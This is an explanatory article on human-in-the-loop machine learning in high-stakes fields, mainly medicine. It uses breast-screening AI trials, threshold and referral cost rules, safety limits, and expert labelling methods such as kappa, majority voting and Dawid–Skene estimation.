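# Human-in-the-loop machine learning where errors are too costly

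## How a machine-learning model is built, and where people take part

Human-in-the-loop machine learning uses human judgement as a step in building, testing or using a machine-learning model. Such a model is a program that turns an input, such as an X-ray image, into an answer. A computer builds the model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit a collection of examples, so no programmer has to write out the rules. People choose those examples, supply the right answers and decide when the model is good enough to release. The practice is common where a mistake can injure or kill, as in medicine, transport and heavy industry.

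Breast screening shows the whole process. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, a set of breast X-rays, every three years. Two trained readers each decide from the mammogram whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, an arbitration panel decides (some centres send every recall to arbitration). Google has built a model that could replace the second reader. It takes the four standard X-ray views and returns a verdict, with boxes around suspicious areas. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested version 1.2 on old mammograms and then ran it alongside working clinics in London (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026).

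### Collecting and labelling the images

People first contribute by choosing whose images the model is trained on. The model learns about breasts only from its training examples, so it may make errors on groups missing from them. The developers used images from several regions, many screening sites and different makes of X-ray machine. They compared the mix with national screening statistics and added images from underrepresented groups where they could.

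The team also had to correct the test data, because local databases were missing some cancers that had appeared between screening rounds. They added known cases until each service's data matched its reported rate. They left out most women who had no later screen to confirm that they were healthy, and acknowledge that this may have removed women whose circumstances kept them from attending regularly.

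Each image then needs a label, the answer from which a model learns or against which it is tested. Here the label is "cancer" or "no cancer". In the test data, "cancer" meant a diagnosis within 39 months of the mammogram, which is the three-year gap between screens plus some slack. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020), which tested the model's first version, explains why the follow-up is so long. A woman without symptoms gets a biopsy only if a reader found her mammogram suspicious. With a short follow-up, a cancer that the readers missed is therefore recorded as "no cancer", and the readers look more accurate than they are.

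Many kinds of scan are labelled by expert opinion because there is no biopsy to confirm the finding. *Automated pulmonary nodule classification from low-dose CT images using ERBNet* used a public collection of 888 chest scans. Four radiologists marked each scan, first alone and then after seeing one another's marks, and a spot on the lung counted as a nodule if at least three agreed. Labels made this way include any mistakes the experts share.

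### Training and tuning

Developers usually split the labelled examples into three sets. *Application of YOLO-v7 and YOLO-v8 Transfer Learning Models in Breast Lesion Classification*, for instance, used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

In training, the computer runs an image through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times. The model receives images and labels, but usually no explanation of why a label is right. Engineers choose the model's structure and how long training runs. People can also take a larger part. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) describes a system called Flock, in which online workers suggest traits that might predict the answer and an algorithm calculates how much weight to give each.

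Developers use the validation data for tuning, which means adjusting the settings that training does not determine. For a medical model, the most consequential setting is the threshold. The model gives each mammogram a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a case is flagged. Two kinds of error remain at any threshold. A false negative is a cancer that the model passes as healthy, and a false positive is a healthy woman whom it flags.

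McKinney and colleagues tested the same model on their UK data with a very low threshold and a very high one. With the low threshold, 99.99% of the women the model passed were free of cancer, but it passed only 41% of the healthy women. With the high threshold, about 86% of the women it flagged had cancer, but it found only 41% of the cancers.

Choosing a point between these means judging which error is worse and how many extra recalls a clinic can handle. Kelly and colleagues chose the point separately for each screening service, using a tuning set of earlier cases from women who were not in the test set. They aimed for the highest sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) that the service could tolerate.

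It would be simpler to decree that every woman with, say, a 2% chance of cancer is to come back. That requires calibration, a match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right: of 1,000 women with a stated risk of 2%, about 20 should turn out to have cancer. Kelly and colleagues found that their model's scores were not perfectly calibrated as probabilities of disease, so people had to find the threshold by trial on local cases. (Medical papers often use "recalibration" for resetting a threshold, which is a different operation.)

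### Testing on held-out data

A model can do well on its training images by fitting chance patterns in them, so a fair test needs images that weren't used to build it. Kelly and colleagues replaced any woman whose mammograms had already been used to train or test the model. That left 115,973 women, 2,001 of whom had cancer by the 39-month definition.

The model flagged 54.1% of the cancers, while the first human reader flagged 43.7%. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the healthy women, against the reader's 95.2%. The model missed cancer in about 920 women, compared with 1,130 for the reader, but gave about 6,500 false alarms, compared with 5,500. That is roughly five extra false alarms for each extra cancer flagged. Both detection rates look low because the count includes cancers found up to three years later, some of which may not have been visible at screening. The model flagged 91.3% of the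 cancers that screening caught at the time.

A flag also falls short of a diagnosis. The model flagged a quarter of the cancers that later appeared between screening rounds, and its box was on the actual tumour in only 58% of those it flagged.

Before this test began, the trial's managers decided that the model would pass if it was at most five percentage points worse than the first reader. A breast radiologist also looked at the cases where the model's box barely overlapped the marked tumour, because the automatic rule for a "hit" was unreliable there.

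### Release, monitoring and retraining

Before release, someone has to write down the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For this model, it excludes breast implants, small image files and any examination with more or fewer than the four standard views. The excluded women still need two human readers. They made up 8.7% of the 50,000 women in a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026).

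From November 2023 to February 2024, the model ran at 12 London sites without affecting anyone's care. The team had set the model's thresholds using images from around 2016. At the two services involved, the model would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

This was a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. The model could still tell cancers from healthy breasts at least as well as before. Given one of each at random, it still scored the cancer higher about 98 times in 100. But its scores had changed while the threshold stayed the same. Newer X-ray machines were one likely cause. In the older data, too, the model had recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer machine, compared with 6.3% of those X-rayed on its predecessor from the same maker.

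After about two weeks the team reset the thresholds. The model's recall rate fell to 6.7% in the first service and 10% in the second, compared with 4.7% for first readers in both. The target was a gap of no more than two points, so the second service was still well outside it.

Shift can also make a model flag fewer cases, which is harder to notice. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) used a single threshold for a different commercial model on three makes of machine in a Swiss programme. The model flagged 23.5% of mammograms from the Siemens machines but only 5% from the Philips machines. The Philips machines took a quarter of the mammograms but accounted for 12 of the 16 cancers that the radiologists had found and the model missed. Someone monitoring only the flag rate would have thought Philips the least worrying of the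 three makes. Setting a separate threshold for each make reduced the misses to 14, eight of them on Philips machines, and the researchers concluded that some machines may be unfit for use with the model at any threshold.

Monitoring after release has to rely on indirect signs because the true labels take years to arrive. The London team watched the recall rate because it had no better measure. Their study found 73 cancers, and they estimate that properly checking a single subgroup of women would take 150 to 200 cancers. They expect that changing the threshold can correct for moderate drift, but a large change in how the images are made may require retraining. Retraining requires new images and new labels, and people take part in each step again.

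### Two meanings of one phrase

In all the work described so far, people shape the model before it analyzes a given woman's mammogram, and they don't need to see that mammogram themselves. This is the first sense of "human in the loop", and the main one in machine learning.

In the second sense, a person approves or overrules the model's individual decisions once it is in use. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards*, a guide for practitioners, uses the term this way to describe checkpoints at which experts review decisions before they take effect. A British trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening that began in November 2026 also works this way. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, written for China's Xinhua news agency, that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women and that at least one radiologist will still read every mammogram. In a related arrangement,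 called "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

The two senses are easy to confuse, but neither kind of work can replace the other. Careful labelling does not catch the errors a model makes in use, and a reviewer who overrules the model does not change it unless someone feeds the correction back into training. Reviewers can also undo what the builders achieved. Warren and colleagues had 22 readers arbitrate cases in which Google's model had replaced the second reader. Arbitration removed most of the false positives. But the first reader and the model between them had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that would appear between screening rounds, and only 8.8% remained flagged after arbitration, a loss that a test of the model alone would not have shown.

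Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, would go further and keep "human in the loop" for systems in which the machine decides and people guide it, using "AI in the loop" where a person decides with a machine's help. They argue that accuracy is a reasonable measure for the first, but that the second calls for measuring what happens to the patient. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the phrase "human in the loop" does damage when people apply it to decisions made once a system is in use, because it suggests safety but leaves unclear what the person does. They advise asking first whether the human takes part during learning or during decision-making.

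### Where the phrase came from, and how surveys divide the field

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than its use in machine learning. In simulation, it describes systems such as flight simulators, where a person at the controls changes the outcome. In control engineering, Wilson and colleagues point to an early diagram by Sheridan and co-workers that shows a remote operator as part of the circuit running from a robot's sensors to its motors and back. This was a literal loop, with information travelling one way and instructions the other.

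Interactive machine learning emerged in the early 2000s. In this method, a person corrects a model, sees the changed output and corrects it again. *Towards Teachable Conversational Agents* (2021) credits Fails and Olsen with an early comparison of interactive and classical machine learning, and with an interactive tool for image recognition.

Surveys divide the field in different ways. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) groups work by whether people intervene in processing the data, training the model, or designing a system around it. Wang and colleagues follow the model's life cycle and identify who takes part at each stage, from paid online workers to engineers and specialists. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods by who controls the learning. At one end is active learning,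 where the model controls the process by selecting the examples for people to label.

*Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) is the most practical of these works. It describes ten reusable designs: four for training, four for operation and two for cooperation between person and model. It therefore covers both senses of "human-in-the-loop". In one training pattern, people invent inputs that cause the model to make mistakes, and in one operating pattern, the system passes only uncertain cases to a person.

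Practitioners' guides commonly recommend involving people where errors would have serious consequences. In such cases, Andersen and Maalej recommend that an expert make every decision and use the model for second opinions. The Alan Turing Institute lists the level of risk among the triggers for mandatory review, with medical diagnosis as its example. Neither gives a rule for how serious an error must be to justify the expense of involving a person.

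## How the cost of an error decides whether a person is needed

Whether a person's judgement on a case is worth its price depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the model gets the case wrong, h the chance that the person does, L the loss from an error and r the cost of the person's time. If the model decides alone, the expected loss (the average over many such cases) is pL. If the person decides, it is r + hL, because the review costs the same whether or not the person is right. Referral, which means passing the case from the model to a person, therefore pays when

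pL > r + hL, which is the same as p − h > r/L.

Suppose a review costs $20. If an error costs $200, r/L is 0.1, so review saves money only if the person's error rate is more than 10 percentage points below the model's. If an error costs $100,000, the required margin falls to 0.02 percentage points, or two fewer errors in 10,000 cases. The table gives the expected cost per case for a model with a 3% error rate.

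| Loss from an error | Model alone | Person who errs 1% of the time | Person who errs 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $6 | $22 | $26 |
| $1,000 | $30 | $30 | $50 |
| $100,000 | $3,000 | $1,020 | $3,020 |

When an error causes a large loss, human review is worth paying for even if the person is only slightly more accurate than the model. If the person errs as often as the model, review adds $20 to the cost without reducing errors, so it isn't justified however large the loss. If the person errs more often, referral does more harm as the stakes rise. The argument for human review therefore needs both high stakes and evidence that the person does better than the model on the cases in question.

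The same comparison applies when people build a model, where p is the chance that an automatic label is wrong and r is the price of an expert's label. L is harder to estimate, because one bad label among thousands may barely change the model, while a consistent mistake in the labels can train the model to repeat a dangerous error.

### Setting the threshold when one error is worse

So far every error has cost the same. In screening, a false negative usually costs far more than a false positive. Call the two costs C_FN and C_FP, and let q be the chance that a case is positive. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, and passing it has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

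q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, a case should be flagged when the probability that it is positive is above 50%. If a false negative is 500 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold drops to 1/501, or about 0.2%. Of 501 cases right at that threshold, 500 will be false alarms on average, and flagging them all is still correct if the 500-to-1 ratio is right.

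*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version that also counts the cost of correct decisions. For instance, a woman whose cancer is found still needs a biopsy, so C_FN should cover only the harm of a miss beyond that of the biopsy. Elkan also points out that acting on the less likely answer can be right. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

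The formula can also be used to work backwards from a threshold to the ratio of harms it implies. Recalling every woman with at least a 2% chance of cancer means treating a missed cancer as 49 times as bad as a needless recall. A team that sets its threshold by how many recalls a clinic can handle is also choosing a ratio, even if nobody calculates it.

### Chow's rule

The threshold formula allows only two actions, flag or pass. Chow added a third, declining to answer, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If an error costs 1 and declining costs a fixed amount c, the model should decline whenever its chance of error is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2, in which the model answers "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 80%, answers "negative"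 when it is below 20%, and declines in between.

This is the referral rule for a reviewer who is equally reliable on every case. Dividing pL > r + hL by L gives p > h + r/L, so c is h + r/L. If the reviewer never errs, c is r/L.

When a false negative costs much more than a false positive, the middle band is lopsided because the model must be more certain to pass a case by itself than to flag one. Suppose a false positive costs $200, a false negative costs $100,000, and a review by someone who never errs costs $20. If q is the probability that a case is positive, the model should pass the case by itself only if q × $100,000 is below $20, which means q is below 0.02%. It should flag the case by itself only if (1 − q) × $200 is below $20, which means q is above 90%. The person should review everything in between.

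### Learned referral

Reviewers are better at some cases than others. Learned referral, or "learning to defer", uses records of a person's past answers to estimate which cases that person is likely to get right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if reviews are free, referring a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right minimizes errors. Including a fee for the review gives the rule p − h > r/L again, now applied to each case separately.

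To train such a system, developers need examples with both the correct answer and the person's answer. The model has one output for each possible answer and one for "refer". Training minimises −log s(correct answer), plus −log s(refer) on the examples that the person got right, where s is the share of its total weight that the model puts on an output. The model thus learns to favour "refer" on the kinds of case that the person tends to get right. In use, it refers a case if "refer" is the highest output.

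A simpler method is to train the model alone, estimate how confident the model and the person each are, and use the more confident one's decision. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail. For example, a model may be so simple that it can learn only one of two groups of patients well, while the person judges the larger group perfectly. If the model is trained on all the patients, it fits a compromise between the groups and does badly on both. If its training accounts for the person's strengths, it can learn the smaller group well and leave the larger one to the person.

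Most experiments in this field use simulated people, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, covering 14 conditions. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. Ordinary learned referral also reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When the system could also choose whether to show the radiologist the AI's answer, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a person.

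The gain was large even though the three parties were nearly equal, because they were good at different conditions. A version given only the condition in question did as well as any that also used the image. But different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers had to pool them into one composite reader, which doesn't correspond to any real radiologist. They also measured plain accuracy, which counts a missed fracture and a false alarm as equal errors.

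A person's error rate also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. That 11-point drop is bigger than the margin required in the $200 example, so a referral that saves money in the early morning could lose money by late morning.

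Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks a person's recent record and refers fewer cases to them when that record worsens. It did better than ordinary learned referral in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in those tests were simulated. The system also needs someone to check the person's recent answers, which can take years in breast screening.

The cost of review, r, also varies. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats reviewers as a limited resource, so r depends on how busy they are. Spending an hour on one doubtful scan delays the rest of the queue by an hour.

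### Why safety engineers also set limits

Expected cost is a sum, so a large enough saving in one place can offset a serious danger in another. Safety engineers instead compare risk with a limit. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts for that use.

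The report lists the steps of a safety assessment. Take, as an illustration, a factory robot arm that uses a camera to avoid people.

1. In hazard analysis, engineers identify what could go wrong and why. The arm might strike a worker because the camera does not recognise someone who is crouching.
2. In risk assessment, they judge how likely and how serious each hazard is, and so which ones to deal with first.
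3. They then develop a safeguard for each risk. Here it could be a floor mat that cuts the power when anyone steps on it.
4. The safety requirements state what the system has to achieve and how to test it, such as how quickly the arm must stop.

Design, testing, monitoring and certification follow. The process can result in adding a human reviewer, but in this example a floor mat works better because nobody could intervene quickly enough.

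Engineers often express the required reliability as one of four safety integrity levels. Traffic lights might need level 1, while an aircraft's electronic flight controls need level 4. The National Academies compared such requirements with the performance of machine learning at the end of 2024. The best vision model they cite classified 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Safety-critical systems commonly require an error rate of one in a billion, and the model's 3% error rate is 30 million times higher. The comparison is loose because a misclassified image does not necessarily cause an accident. The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods could not close the gap alone.

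A human checker could not close this gap either. If a person reviewed every output of that model and missed only one error in a hundred, three errors would remain in every 10,000 cases, still 300,000 times the permitted rate. People controlling a machine also lose track of the situation, miss warnings and take wrong actions. The committee instead suggests combining components that fail in different ways, such as cameras with radar and laser sensors, or relying on the model only when its own uncertainty estimate is low.

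### How a good average hides a dangerous case

According to the National Academies, machine-learned components have high error rates because sensors capture only part of their surroundings (a camera cannot see behind a parked van) and because the models are statistical, so some error always remains. The National Academies also found that these components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

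The discounting comes from ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the examples. Suppose a car's detector meets 100,000 pedestrians, 100 of them in thick fog. It misses 50 in the fog and 50 of the others, an average error of 0.1%. Further training cuts the misses outside the fog to 25 but raises those in the fog to 70. Total misses fall from 100 to 95, which lowers the average error and, if every miss costs the same, the expected cost. But the chance of missing a pedestrian in the fog has risen from 50% to 70%.

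The referral rule also fails here if p is the detector's average error rate. That average is about 0.1%, so a person who errs 0.1% of the time seems to add nothing, although that person might be far better than the detector in fog.

The committee recommends dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting a separate accuracy target for each. Developers then collect enough examples of every scenario and give more weight in training to errors that would do more harm. People do much of this work before the model exists. The committee advises having several teams write the requirements independently, because agreement among them suggests that the requirements are sound. A separate team should specify and collect the test data.

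Expected cost is also hard to use in practice when disasters are rare. If an accident would cost $10 billion and its yearly chance is somewhere between one in 10 million and one in 100,000, the expected cost is anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $20,000 a year could be a waste of money or well worth buying, depending on the accident's true probability, which nobody has measured.

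Setting a limit still takes judgement. The National Academies acknowledge that tolerable risk is difficult to define, differs between uses and has to be worked out among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. Tolerating too much risk gets people hurt, while tolerating too little can block useful inventions. Limits can be used to rule out some designs, and expected cost then helps to choose among the rest.

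### Whether the model's chance of error is known

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are exact. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that exact probabilities are impossible to know in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong.

Precise probability estimates matter less when the threshold is moderate. With c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether a case has an 88% or a 96% chance of being positive, because both are above 80%. Precision matters a great deal at the extreme thresholds that high stakes produce. As errors become more costly, a smaller chance of error is enough to justify involving a person, and that chance is harder to measure. A model with a true error rate of 0.02% makes two errors in 10,000 cases on average,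 but a test of that size could easily turn up none or four.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the known answers are hard to tell apart, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. Most classifiers learn how inputs relate to answers but little about which inputs are common, so their confidence can reveal ambiguity but not novelty. A model trained on two diseases may confidently diagnose a third as one of them, and a referral rule based on its confidence will not send that case to a person.

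A separate novelty detector helps, but the National Academies warn that it will never be perfect. Models learn the features that their training task requires, so they may miss a new kind of object that differs in some other way.

Even a well-measured p goes out of date, as the model's scores did in the London screening trial. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) note in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model's performance can decline after release while the computers running it show nothing unusual.

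### Whether the loss can be priced

L can measure things other than money. Elkan allows for costs such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, as long as they are all on one scale and measured from the same starting point. People get this wrong even with loans. Elkan criticises a well-known credit dataset that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. The bank has the same amount of cash after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal.

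Deciding whether to refer a case to a person often requires only a rough estimate of what an error costs. If a person errs two percentage points less often than the model and a review costs $20, referral is worthwhile whenever an error costs more than $1,000, so valuing a death at $1 million or $10 million leads to the same decision. The threshold for raising an alarm is more sensitive to the estimate. If the assumed cost of a missed case rises from 500 to 5,000 times that of a false alarm, the threshold falls from about 0.2% to 0.02%, which could produce many more false alarms.

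When nobody can agree on the cost of an error, developers can instead limit the share of cases the classifier declines to decide. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes one such method, by Pietraszek, though it still needs the relative costs of the errors. Laws that require human oversight for whole categories of use avoid the need to calculate these costs.

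### Whether the person judges independently and in time

The rule requires the person's error rate on the cases the model refers, which tend to be the difficult ones. A radiologist who errs on 1% of ordinary scans may err on 30% of blurred scans. If the model also errs on 30% of them, referral gains nothing.

The reviewer may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose the model errs in 3% of cases and a person working alone errs in 1%, but the person copies the model's answer in 99 cases out of 100. The combined error rate is then 2.98%. If each error costs $100,000, the review saves an average of $20 a case, which is exactly its price. The review therefore breaks even on expected cost, but it prevents almost none of the model's errors. An engineer who counted on the 1% figure would face nearly three times as many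 errors as expected.

Late answers can cancel the benefit in the same way. If a late answer does as much harm as a wrong one, the person in this example loses the whole two-point advantage once about 2% of answers are late. A larger L does not help, because it also increases the harm from late answers.

A car travelling at speed cannot wait for a person to decide. The National Academies suggest that if the car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer, which gives the system more time and a better view.

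## How experts label data and settle disagreements

Labelling projects rarely have correct answers to check the labels against. A hospital that already had the correct diagnosis for every scan would not need to pay radiologists to label them. Project managers therefore ask several people to label the same cases and look at where they disagree. A disagreement means that somebody is wrong or that the case has no clear answer, and the managers then have to find out which.

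### The steps of a labelling project

Experts start with written guidelines that define a positive case and explain how to handle borderline ones. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, two experts judged whether 51 facts that language models had extracted from biomedical texts were correct. They agreed on only 55%, mainly because one was stricter. When they scored the same facts again under written rules, they agreed on 92%, although having seen the facts before may have helped.

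Labellers then do a pilot round on a small number of cases, which exposes situations that the guidelines don't cover. In *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*, two labellers read radiology notes in rounds of 10, 100, 200 and 334, and settled their disagreements after each round. A misunderstanding found in the first ten notes takes far less work to fix than one found after 600.

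Specialists need training too, because they may have learned different conventions. Three lung specialists went through 391 examples together before labelling ultrasound images separately for *Explainability of a Deep Learning Model for Mediastinal Lymph Node Station Classification*. Projects that also use non-specialists can set an entrance test. Urologists, other doctors, engineers and lay people outlined kidneys in images from operations for *Automatic Kidney Image Segmentation During Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*. They had to score at least 80% in general training and 90% on the kidney tasks.

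At least two people then label each case without seeing each other's answers. In *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies*, the X-ray readers also could not see the model's output, the patient's history or earlier reports. They disagreed on 4.74% of cases, which went to a third radiologist.

Projects that skip independent labelling lose information they cannot recover later. Two specialists labelled scans together for *Automated FDG uptake/PET-CT fused scan diagnosis of various lymph node tumors*, so nobody can tell how often they would have disagreed. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, a senior expert decided the final label for 115 nerve blocks after seeing three colleagues' labels. The senior expert agreed with the majority every time but may have been influenced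 by it, so the agreement does not confirm that the majority was right.

After collecting the independent labels, the managers measure agreement and settle disputes. They can also check the labellers' accuracy by mixing in cases with known answers. For *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images*, pathologists labelled test images in advance. Online workers had to pass a quiz on test images before they could start, and had to stay accurate on more of them to continue.

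*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and Weru, 2024) compared the work of 924 labellers from four labelling companies and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. It found that the companies' internal quality checks improved the labels only marginally, if at all, while better instructions improved them substantially.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two labellers give the same answer. It flatters them when most cases are negative, because two people who nearly always say "negative" will agree most of the time even if they are guessing. Kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, then

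kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two graders label 100 scans as follows.

| | Grader 2: positive | Grader 2: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: positive | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Grader 1: negative | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 scans, so A is 0.90. Each calls 10% of the scans positive. If they did so at random, both would say "positive" on 1% of scans (0.1 × 0.1) and "negative" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so E is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

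That low figure reflects a real problem. The graders agreed on only five of the 15 scans that at least one of them called positive. If missing a positive case is the more serious error, those 15 scans matter far more than the 85 that all graders called negative.

Kappa also depends on how common positives are. If the graders had agreed on 45 positives and 45 negatives, with the other ten split evenly as before, they would still agree on 90 scans, but kappa would be 0.80. The two experts who agreed on 92% of the extracted facts had a kappa of only 0.29, because nearly all the facts were correct. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) lists two common verbal scales for kappa, and a value of 0.44 is "weak" on one and "moderate" on the other.

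In three recent studies, agreement between medical experts ranged from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.963. *Report-Level Impact of DL Assistance on Teleradiology Quality Support for Brain Metastases* (2026) reported the highest figure, for two neuroradiologists classifying brain lesions. In *Construction and validation of a multimodal MRI-based deep learning model*, three radiologists reached 0.81 when finding suspicious spots in the prostate, but 0.71 when scoring how suspicious they were. In *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters* (Warmer, Arzideh and colleagues, 2026), two surgeons graded the complications described in 65 letters, with a kappa of 0.75.

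The lowest agreement in the range was among five intensive-care and respiratory doctors, who read 300 notes and judged whether each note's writer thought the patient was improving. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* (Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues, 2026) reports that their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.186. All five agreed on only 32 notes.

A high kappa does not show that the labels are correct. Two graders who make the same mistakes agree perfectly.

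### Majority voting and shared mistakes

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is to ask an odd number of people and take the majority's answer. Suppose three labellers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, meaning one person's mistake on a scan doesn't make a colleague's more likely. All three are right on 72.9% of scans (0.9³), and exactly two are right on another 24.3% (3 × 0.9² × 0.1). The majority is therefore right on 97.2% of scans, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Five such labellers would cut it to 0.9%.

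Now suppose that 6% of the scans contain a smudge that every labeller mistakes for disease. Each labeller is still right 90% of the time overall, because they make fewer mistakes on the other scans. But the majority of three is right on only 93.5% of scans, and a majority of 1,000 could not get past 94%.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this result. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Milder correlation also reduces the value of extra votes. If the correlation between voters is 0.2, the vote varies at least as much as it would with five independent voters, however many people vote.

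The assumption that labellers err independently is most plausible when errors are slips, such as a moment's inattention. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) notes that the assumption fails when labellers share a bias about the content, and that clear rules help because the mistakes that remain are mostly random. Doctors who trained from the same textbook and look at the same blurred image could easily make the same mistake.

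### Estimating each labeller's reliability

A majority vote counts a careless labeller as much as a careful one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They developed the method for patient records, in which several observers may report the same fact differently. It usually starts from the majority vote and then improves on it.

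1. Take the majority's answer as the provisional truth for each case.
2. Compare each labeller with the provisional truth. This gives a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often that person gives each answer when the truth is positive and when it is negative. Estimate how common positives are, too.
3. Use these rates to calculate a new probability that each case is positive, giving more weight to reliable labellers.
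4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of all scans are positive, and the method has estimated that one labeller is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The most reliable labeller says "positive" and the other two say "negative". If the scan is positive, the chance of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.152. If it is negative, the chance is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.018. The probability that the scan is positive is therefore 0.152/0.170, or about 89%, even though the majority said "negative".

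The confusion matrix also separates false positives from false negatives. If a labeller marks every doubtful case positive, their positive labels are weak evidence and their negative labels are strong evidence, but majority voting gives both the same weight.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared majority voting with the Dawid–Skene method in a simulation with 12 artificial labellers, two of whom were usually wrong. With three labels per item and error rates that depended on the true answer, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the correct labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%. When mediocre labellers replaced the two bad ones, which is closer to a panel of trained doctors, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

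The method needs enough cases per person. If someone has labelled 20 scans, two of them positive, there is almost no data for estimating how often that person misses disease. The method also assumes independent errors, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, so shared mistakes can lead to a wrong label, just as they can in a vote. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which were built from much the same data. A calculation that assumes independence picks the wrong answer, even when it starts from each judge's true error rates, because it counts the two similar judges as independent evidence.

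### Adjudication by a panel

Discussion can correct some errors that voting leaves in place, because a labeller who has noticed something the others missed can point it out. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, tested how much this matters for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists, working alone, each graded 1,958 photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point scale. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on, partly online and partly in live sessions, until all three accepted one grade.

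Each specialist working alone had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the final grades rated moderate or worse. Their majority vote found 88.1%, so voting would have missed nearly one case in eight. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale, was still 0.91 between the majority vote and the final grades, so a project that checked only kappa would have had little reason to hold the discussions.

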